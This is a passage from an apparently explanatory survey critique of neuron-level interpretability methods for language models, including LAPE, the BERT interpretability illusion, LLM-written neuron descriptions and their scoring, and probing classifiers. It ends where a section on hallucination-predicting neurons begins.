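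Some evidence suggests that the simple difference used by Probeless picks out meaningful neurons. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in one layer of multilingual BERT. The top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French shared 70 neurons, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Probeless also agreed best with the other methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison of six rankings.

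Suau and colleagues list the best neuron's average precision for many word senses, and the values are high, including 0.9999 for "elevator" and 0.9990 for "journalist". But a neuron could score this high by tracking the word rather than its sense, unless the comparison sentences use the same word with a different meaning.

### One table, read in two directions

The survey describes all neuron search as taking a concept as input and returning neurons. This doesn't quite fit Mu and Andreas, who start from a neuron and look for the description that overlaps with it most. Any of these scores can fill a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. A researcher can then take the highest value in a column to find the best neuron for a concept, or in a row to find the best concept for a neuron. Whether the concept or the neuron is the input therefore depends more on the researcher's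 purpose than on the score.

Mu and Andreas describe neurons by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(cat OR car) AND white". These combined descriptions suit polysemantic neurons. Mu and Andreas applied the method to 1,024 neurons in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

But the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) puts a full search in Mu and Andreas's setting at 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. In practice, software uses beam search, which builds a description step by step and keeps only the best few candidates at each step. This can miss the best description if the partial descriptions leading to it score poorly.

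### Activation entropy and language neurons

Researchers now often use a fourth score to find neurons that are specific to a language. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it as language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They give the model texts in several languages and calculate $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ for which a neuron's activation is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum to get $p'_k$, and calculate the entropy:

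$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

A neuron's entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the sum of its activation rates, and high when the rates are similar across languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of English tokens and 3% of German tokens. Its entropy is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the maximum entropy, about 1.10.

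Entropy doesn't measure how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.03% each of English and German tokens has the same entropy, 0.37, as one active on 60% and 3%. Tang and colleagues therefore add a minimum activation probability. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), they set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Neurons that several languages share can still qualify.

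These cut-offs affect the results a great deal. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps 1% to 5% of neurons, or roughly 4,600 to 22,900 in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and calls the method "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Its minimum activation rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.554, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. This rules out neurons that respond to anything rarer, such as a particular verb ending.

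It is also hard to tell what a "language neuron" tracks. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses LAPE and more carefully calls the resulting units "language-associated". As its title indicates, it concludes that script matters more than linguistic structure in these models. A low-entropy neuron associated with Russian might only be responding to Cyrillic letters, and a corpus with one script per language can't separate the effect of script from that of language.

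Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, raise two further objections to LAPE. It treats all negative activations as "off", although they can carry information. It also works best when the concept is present in every token, as French is in a French text, whereas many words in a text about Korean culture have nothing to do with Korea.

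### The BERT illusion

The survey rates all corpus-based methods as global because they collect evidence over many inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether this evidence carries over from one corpus to another. They used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT produces a 768-number vector for each sentence. For a given neuron, the researchers looked at the ten sentences with the highest value.

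The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer suggested a clear label in each of three corpora, but the labels were unrelated. On Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and started with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random sample. Both readers found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

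The researchers also tried random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 neurons with random weights. Both readers found a pattern for 27 of the 33 directions, about the same rate as for neurons. So a clear pattern in the top sentences is not evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random mixture of neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, BERT places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence has an extreme value in some direction, its neighbours, which share its topic, tend to have high values too. Second, the four corpora occupy mostly separate regions, so the extreme sentences in each come from different clusters. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. The six annotators' individual averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

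The problem extends beyond the top ten sentences. The researchers also split each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. This is still far more than chance would produce, so some relationships do hold generally. But most of the relationships found in one corpus did not hold in at least one other, which is a problem for neuron search as well.

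The study used whole-sentence vectors, mostly from BERT's final layer, and the illusion may be weaker for the hidden units in newer models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote a particular next token should behave more consistently, and it draws its examples from at least two parts of a mixed corpus. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text. The survey's term "global" is therefore best read as "global to one corpus", and a label is more trustworthy if it holds in several corpora.

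### Cost, labels and groups

The survey's high scalability rating for automated methods is reasonable. One pass over the corpus gives activations for every neuron, and the difference of means needs only two running sums per neuron. Average precision is more demanding because it requires sorting. Storing the activations of all 458,752 hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B for a million tokens, at two bytes each, would take about 918 gigabytes, which is manageable, and software can also process a few layers at a time. The low rating for concept search with a human reader is also fair, for the same reason as with visualisation.

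Neuron search doesn't require anyone to read examples, but it does require labels, and some take more work to produce than others. LAPE requires only the language of each text. For grammatical attributes, Antverg and Belinkov used sentences that linguists had annotated word by word. Labels also limit the search to concepts chosen in advance, which excludes those that nobody would have thought to label, such as "a second food joining the first".

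All of these methods score neurons one at a time, so they can miss groups. If the six words above also included "tree", a neuron that is on for all nouns would be wrong about "tree", and a neuron that is on for all words ending in -s would be wrong about "runs", so each would have an overlap of 3/4 with "plural noun". Only the plural nouns turn both neurons on, so together they identify the concept perfectly, but a ranking of single neurons would not show this. The top ten neurons can also all carry the same information, which makes the list look more informative than it is.

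### Correlation and effect

The survey correctly marks corpus-based methods "no" for causation. The closest to an exception is a test by Na and colleagues, who blanked out each concept in the input and measured how much the network's error changed. In a news classifier, concepts with a larger effect had more units aligned to them (a correlation of 0.49), although a concept's frequency predicted the number of units better (0.73). But blanking out a word shows only that the word matters to the network, not that the network uses the units aligned to it.

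Researchers have since switched off neurons chosen by corpus statistics, with mixed results. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B by the average size of their activations on a set of programming problems, then set the top five feed-forward neurons in each layer to zero. Accuracy on a second set of programming problems fell from 83.5% to 3.7%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%.

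However, accuracy on the first set of programming problems, which the researchers had used to choose the neurons, only fell from 82.3% to 81.8%. If these neurons were necessary for programming in general, accuracy should have fallen sharply on both sets. They may instead matter for something specific to the second set, such as its format. An average can also be misleading because a neuron that is moderately active on every input can have the same average as one that is extremely active on a few. Wang and colleagues' own score penalises this kind of unevenness, and the neurons it selected had effects more specific to programming.

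Yamamoto and colleagues had less success with activation probabilities. Switching off neurons chosen by LAPE, or by a variant designed for culture, had a negligible effect on the scores of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. When they used gradients to choose about 8,000 neurons instead, accuracy on questions about everyday life in different cultures fell from 64% to 38%. This shows that neurons can be selectively active on a kind of text and still contribute almost nothing to a task that seems closely related. It isn't a fair test of LAPE, though, because LAPE looks for language and not culture, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the published results for the variant.

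## Neuron descriptions written by language models

In concept search, a language model can replace the person or parser that names what a neuron's top passages have in common. It writes free-text descriptions, as a person would, and can do so for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. One model, the explainer, receives passages with the neuron's activation beside each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a description. A second model, the simulator, receives this description and some passages without activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both roles. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

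$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The imagined neuron has activations of 4.1 at "Obama", 3.8 at "Netanyahu" and zero at the other six words. Given the description "names of persons", a simulator might predict 10 for both names and 0 elsewhere. The correlation would be 0.999, because correlation ignores the difference in scale. Given "names", the simulator would also predict 10 for "USA", and the correlation would fall to 0.74. But "politicians" would score as well as "names of persons", so a high score is weak evidence for a description unless the passages include words that distinguish it from the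 alternatives.

### The first results

GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports "over 1,000" neurons with a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later checked the published descriptions and counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. Choi and colleagues report an average score of only 0.151.

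A low score can mean that the description is bad or that no short description fits the neuron, and OpenAI mentions both possibilities. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people, so some of the low scores were due to bad descriptions. But a neuron might respond to many unrelated concepts, or to a single concept that people have no word for, in which case a better explainer wouldn't help much.

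Bills and colleagues found that average scores rose when they used more capable explainers, and when they asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

### A trained explainer

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce made the method cheap enough to use on a much newer model. Their explainer writes 25 descriptions per neuron from varying sets of 10 to 20 top passages, and they keep the one with the highest simulator score. Generating many descriptions helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst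 was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

Scoring so many descriptions with a large simulator would have been too slow, so the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly. They also trained the explainer, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that it needed fewer attempts to produce a good description.

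On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those of a human expert scored 0.55. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the expert, one of the researchers, could also see the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron against the explainer's 25. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions like the ones it was scoring. With a larger simulator that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher on average, but by less (0.38 against 0.34). The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same descriptions shows how much a score depends on the simulator. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the descriptions became four times better, especially since the model and the texts changed too.

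### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly, so NeuronScope (Liu and colleagues, January 2026) gives such a neuron several. A language model first writes long, inclusive descriptions of the top passages, and another step splits them into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". Software turns each condition into a vector and groups similar ones, treating each group as one meaning. For each meaning, a model receives the earlier descriptions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the software keeps the best. This cycle repeats up to five times.

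Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They compared the full method with a version that stops before the revision. Averaged over the four layers, the results are:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
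| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision raised the score in every layer, by about 0.05 to 0.10. This is good evidence that feedback from activations helps, as Bills and colleagues already found with their counterexamples. It is much weaker evidence that splitting a neuron into several meanings helps, because the versions with and without revision both split neurons. The paper compares NeuronScope with Choi and colleagues' method only by showing a few descriptions side by side, without scores.

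Part of the gain may also come from luck, because when software picks the highest-scoring of up to 40 candidates, some of those it picks will have scored well by chance. Choi and colleagues checked this by scoring their selected descriptions again on fresh passages. The two scores differed by 0.04 on average, which is close to the whole gain for Llama.

The number of meanings is even less certain. For one Llama neuron, the description from Choi and colleagues' method was names of US cities, particularly in connection with universities. NeuronScope split this into the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. These are one concept at three levels of generality, so they hardly show that the neuron is polysemantic. The final descriptions can also omit a meaning. For another neuron, the first draft was about words like "Calculate"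 and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mention calculation.

### Does the neuron activate on all and only the right texts?

Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions more directly, without a simulator. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the method's best results, the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. If a description is correct, the neuron should activate on everything that fits it and on nothing else.

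One test checked whether a neuron activates on everything its description covers. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday". A second test checked whether the neuron activates on nothing else. It took text that activated the neuron from a large corpus, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the text fit the description. The "days of the week" neuron also activated somewhere in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

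On average, only 64% of the texts that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron (a precision of 0.64), and only half of the texts that activated it fit the description (a recall of 0.50).

The test may be a little harsh, because it counts any activation above zero. If a neuron activates strongly on days of the week and barely on "Philadelphia", the description is penalized as much as if the two activations were equally strong. But this can't explain the low precision, since a neuron whose activation doesn't even reach zero on "Thursday" clearly does not match its description.

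How can a description with a score above 0.8 be wrong so often? According to Huang and colleagues, the score came from only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if a passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is

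$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

In the other 99.5% of cases, the wrong description can get a perfect score.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a similar problem with a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that predicts high activation at every "stop" can still get a high correlation with the unit's actual activations.

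### Sanity checks for the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) collected 19 studies that evaluate descriptions of neurons or similar units in language and vision models. They showed that nearly all of these studies use a formula to compute a score from a list of activations, one per text or token, and a list of labels that mark where the described concept is present. The labels may come from annotators, a simulator or the prompts used to generate the texts. Oikarinen and colleagues call this framework NeuronEval, and they used it to compare 18 scoring formulas.

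A good formula should give the correct description a higher score than one that is too narrow or too broad. Neither recall nor precision does this alone. For a neuron that activates on pets, "animal" has the same recall as "pet", because every text that activates the neuron is about an animal. "Dog" has the same precision as "pet", because every text about a dog activates the neuron.

The missing-labels test checks whether a formula penalises descriptions that are too narrow. It first calculates the score for labels that match the neuron well. It then deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, as if the description covered only half of the concept, and recalculates the score. The formula passes for that neuron if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

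Conversely, the extra-labels test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random texts, as if the description were too broad. The score should again fall by more than 0.001. The researchers ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A formula passes if it is right for more than 90% of neurons in every case.

In a simple example, 10 of 10,000 texts contain a concept, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on those 10 and 0 on the rest. With the correct labels, every formula in the table below gives a score of 1. The second column shows the score when 5 labels are missing, and the third shows it when 10 wrong ones are added. The last two columns give Oikarinen and colleagues' results for real neurons, which the example helps to explain.

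| Formula | 5 labels missing | 10 labels added | Right on missing labels | Right on extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU (overlap) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

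AUC is the chance that a text which activates the neuron has a higher label than one which doesn't, with ties counting as half. The 10 wrong labels barely change it because they are spread among 9,990 texts that don't activate the neuron. The 5 missing labels barely change the mean activation difference for the same reason. Both formulas work much better when the concept is common, but many neurons activate rarely. F1, which combines precision and recall, passes both tests, as do overlap, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

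Failures of recall are particularly important because perhaps the most common kind of evaluation misses them. Showing people a neuron's top passages and asking whether the description fits can't reveal that the description is too broad, however many passages they read. Checking a label by reading coloured text has much the same limitation.

Correlation passes only if the texts are a random sample. When half of them came from the neuron's top activations, it gave the right result on extra labels for only 60.3% of real neurons. Bills and colleagues sampled this way, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors. Choi and colleagues used an even higher share of top passages (20, plus 5 random ones, for each neuron), so their score of 0.61 probably also overrates broad descriptions.

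The mean activation difference failed the tests, which compare different descriptions of one neuron. Probeless uses the same formula to rank different neurons for one concept, with the labels held fixed. The formula's bias toward narrow concepts is therefore a problem for choosing a neuron's label, but less clearly a problem for ranking neurons.

A reliable formula must pass the tests, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also checked whether each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose concept they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for overlap, 0.70 for the mean activation difference and 0.67 for recall. When top passages made up half the sample, correlation fell to 0.66, slightly below recall.

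### The work left to people

Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, describing every feed-forward neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both directions. Their human expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron to describe one direction. Automatic description would therefore get "high" for scalability in the survey's table, since nobody has to read passages for each neuron.

This applies less to methods that do more work per neuron. NeuronScope may write dozens of candidate descriptions per meaning, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this much work may be impractical for every neuron in a very large model. Their experiments covered 2,400 neurons in all.

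People also still make choices that affect every description. Choi and colleagues found that marking the highly active tokens in a passage led to better descriptions than listing each token with its activation. Giving the explainer one worked example was better than giving it several, and asking it to reason step by step made the results worse. These results weren't obvious beforehand, so another team could easily have chosen differently. The corpus matters too. Choi and colleagues used chats and web pages, but the top passages from another corpus could suggest an unrelated label, as BERT's neuron 221 shows.

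Showing the explainer only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly is probably the most important of these choices. Choi and colleagues sometimes wanted to understand behaviour that depended on a neuron's weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover. They also found neurons whose descriptions mentioned the Bible but which were active on unrelated text.

Finally, the descriptions can be ambiguous. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues also ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They suggest that a more formal medium, such as a programming language, might be better. A program would make it clear which texts should activate the neuron, though it is hard to see how a short one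 could capture "negative review".

### From activation to effect

Even a perfect description of when a neuron activates does not explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. The description "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

Huang and colleagues tested for effects by swapping activations between texts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has on the second text while the model processes the first should change the answer to 2001. In general, for a base text $b$ and a source text $s$, the test is whether

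$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $a(s)$ is the neuron's activation on the source text, and $\tau$ picks out the relevant part of the output. The arrow means that the researchers set the neuron to $a(s)$ and let the model compute everything else as usual.

Swapping one neuron is a demanding test because the model may store the year in many neurons, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of the descriptions, and used tasks like unit conversion, verb tense and naming capitals. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well they fitted the concept according to GPT-4's descriptions, and swapped between 1% and 100% of them.

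On every task except numbers, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations were high on the concept's words and low on others had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions mostly did not identify them. The comparison somewhat favours the activation-based method, because that method used activations on the test texts themselves.

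This result is about descriptions from 2023, most of which predicted even activations poorly. Better descriptions might pick out influential neurons more often. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed GPT-2 XL's behaviour as predicted. Arora and colleagues found mixed evidence for Llama. Rescaling the state-capital neuron could change the top answer, but steering the "state" cluster did not. The survey's "no" for causation therefore also applies to descriptions written by language models. They can help researchers choose which neurons to intervene on, but evidence of an effect has to come from the intervention.

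## Probing classifiers trained on activations

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations of many neurons together. It can therefore use neurons that identify a concept only in combination, which the corpus-based scores can miss because they rate one neuron at a time. After training, the probe's weights show which neurons its predictions depend on.

### Training a linear probe

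In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues introduced the linear probe that the survey rates. They studied LSTM networks trained to translate or to predict the next word. To find neurons for parts of speech, they used automatic taggers to label each word in 20,000 sentences as a noun, verb and so on. They then ran the sentences through the translation model and stored 2,000 activations per word.

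Next, they trained a logistic regression classifier on these pairs of activations and labels. It has one weight per neuron for each label. If $z_i$ is the vector of activations at word $i$ and $\theta_l$ the weights for label $l$, the probability of that label is

$$P_\theta(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise the following loss, in which $l_i$ is the correct label:

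$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two penalise large weights, the L1 penalty by the sum of their absolute values and the L2 penalty by the sum of their squares. Using both penalties is called elastic net regularisation.

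Finally, the researchers sorted the neurons for each label by absolute weight. They ignored the sign because a neuron that is active only on singular nouns also helps identify plural nouns, although its weight for "plural noun" would be negative.

A large weight in a probe doesn't always mean the neuron is important. A neuron whose activations are ten times smaller than another's needs ten times the weight to contribute as much. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of activations differs greatly between layers, and they recommend rescaling all neurons to the same mean and spread before training the probe.

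### Two nearly identical neurons

The choice of penalty can change the ranking completely. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, but A's activation is 1% higher. To predict the concept well, the classifier needs weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ such that

$$1.01\,w_A + w_B = 2$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this and give identical predictions, so the penalty alone decides between them:

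| Penalty | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.98 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| L1 and L2 equally | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With L1, the penalty is 1.98 for putting all the weight on A and 2 for putting it all on B, so A gets all the weight. B falls to the bottom of the ranking, tied with neurons unrelated to the concept. On another sample of text, random noise could make B the slightly stronger neuron, and the two would swap places. With L2, the penalty is about 1.98 for splitting the weight and 3.92 for putting it all on A, so both neurons stay near the top.

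L2 can rank informative neurons too low because it splits weight among near-copies. If ten near-copies share a weight of 2, each gets about 0.2, and all of them rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies and a weight of 0.5. L2 also rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide where the list ends. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net as a compromise, with both $\lambda$ values at 0.00001. This lowered accuracy on English parts of speech only slightly, from 94.0% to 93.4%. At the strongest settings they tried, accuracy fell to 14.3%.

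### How many neurons a concept needs

These rankings are the source of the earlier finding that translation models spread nouns over many neurons but names of months over few. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that together held 25% of the total absolute weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons, the end of a sentence took fewer than ten, and names of months took only a couple. In general, categories that keep gaining new words took more neurons than closed categories.

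These counts are rough because they depend on the 25% cut-off and on how far the L2 penalty spreads the weight. The labels also fit the neurons only approximately. The ten words that most activated the "month" neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential".

Low-ranked neurons can still contain information. The trained classifier labelled 69.8% of English words correctly using only the top 10% of neurons, with the rest set to zero, and 15.8% using only the bottom 10%. But new classifiers trained on each group reached 89.1% with the top neurons and 80.6% with the bottom 200, which the first classifier had nearly ignored. Accuracy with all 2,000 neurons was 93.5%.

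*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used $k$-sparse probes, which may use at most $k$ neurons, so a researcher can start with $k = 1$ and see how much accuracy improves as $k$ grows. Checking every group of neurons takes too long, so the researchers first shortlisted neurons by difference of means. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best group on the shortlist. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated.

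"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) probed for over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features needed a combination of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, some broader features, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron, although the paper says it can't prove that these neurons respond to nothing else. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but many individual features didn't follow this trend.

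The errors of a sparse probe can also help show what its neurons represent. If a probe for French flags nearly all French text but also much that isn't French, the neurons may be polysemantic, or they may track something broader, such as Romance languages. If nearly all the text it flags is French but it misses a lot of French, the neurons may track something narrower, such as French nouns.

### Gaussian probes

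A linear probe can only use differences in how high a neuron's activation is. Suppose a neuron averages zero on both singular and plural nouns, but stays within 0.1 of zero on singular nouns and ranges from −2 to 2 on plural ones. A linear probe would give it almost no weight, although an activation of 1.5 clearly indicates a plural.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, introduced a probe that can use such a neuron. For each value $v$ of a grammatical attribute, such as "plural", it fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations, with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. The covariance records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value from the activations $h$:

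$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

The main advantage is speed. Software can get a probe for any group of neurons by keeping their entries in $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ and deleting the rest, without any new training. This makes a greedy search practical. The software first picks the neuron that best predicts the labels on held-out text, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most in combination with those already chosen, up to 50. For BERT's 768 neurons, this search would take about 37,000 training runs if the probe had to be retrained for every candidate group. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later proposed another probe that also works for any group after being trained once.

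Sajjad and colleagues describe the Gaussian probe as limited to single neurons, with a search for groups that takes a lot of computation. This seems a little unfair, since the probe was designed to search for groups with little computation. The search can still miss the best group, because it never drops a neuron it has already picked.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons in the final layer of multilingual BERT held most of the information they could extract about an attribute such as tense or number. In fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, about 10 were enough. (The survey puts the fastText figure at two, but two dimensions gave at best about half of the information that 50 did.)

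These numbers depend on the assumption that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which the researchers agree is unlikely. In fastText, for example, they found two dimensions that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but only after fitting a different distribution, because the Gaussian probe had not favoured that pair. When the assumption fails, adding a neuron can even make the predictions worse. This probe therefore needs 35 neurons, but a better one might need fewer. Many feed-forward hidden units are even further from Gaussian, with activations close to zero on most tokens and high on a few.

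### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised its training data. In Dalvi and colleagues' part-of-speech test on English, a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag labelled 91.6% of words correctly, compared with 93.5% for their probe. On French, two of their four probes did worse than this rule. So a probe could get most of its accuracy by recognising individual words, even if the activations contained nothing about parts of speech in general.

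In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. It assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be a 1 and "dog" always a 0. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (Na and colleagues' selectivity, described earlier, is a different measure.) If one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and another scores 92% and 60%, the second is better evidence that the activations contain the concept, despite its lower accuracy on the real task. According to Sajjad and colleagues, Durrani and colleagues adapted control tasks to neuron-level probes in 2020.

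Limiting a probe to a few neurons also makes it less able to memorise its training data. The risk of memorisation is greatest when a probe has more neurons than training examples. A linear classifier can then usually fit any labels, so high training accuracy isn't evidence that the neurons encode the property being probed.

A control task doesn't show which concept the probe has learned. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a probe for politicians. If every negative example is the name of someone in another profession, the probe may pick a neuron for politics in general, which would also respond to "the Democratic Party". If the negative examples are random words, it may pick a neuron for names of people. The choice of comparison words is as important here as in neuron search.

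### The sentiment neuron

A neuron can be the best single predictor of a concept even when the concept can be predicted without it. The best-known example is the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a large LSTM to predict the next character in product reviews, then trained an L1-regularized probe on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Most of the probe's weight was on one neuron, which predicted sentiment nearly as well as all the neurons together.

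*Interpretability and Feature Representations* reports that removing the sentiment neuron from the probe's input barely affected the probe's accuracy, and that 100 random neurons predicted sentiment better than the sentiment neuron alone. Many other neurons must therefore carry information about sentiment. The L1 penalty made the signal look more concentrated than it was, because once one good predictor has received its weight, the others improve the predictions too little to offset the penalty on their own weights.

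Removing the neuron from the classifier's input doesn't show whether the LSTM itself needs the neuron, because the LSTM's own computation is unchanged. Radford and colleagues found some evidence that the neuron can influence the LSTM's output. When they fixed the neuron's value while the LSTM generated reviews, this made the reviews positive or negative. But the LSTM could still work without the neuron if other neurons normally do the same job.

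### H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 probe to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked six models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without admitting that it didn't know.

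Instead of raw activations, they used each feed-forward neuron's share of its layer's output:

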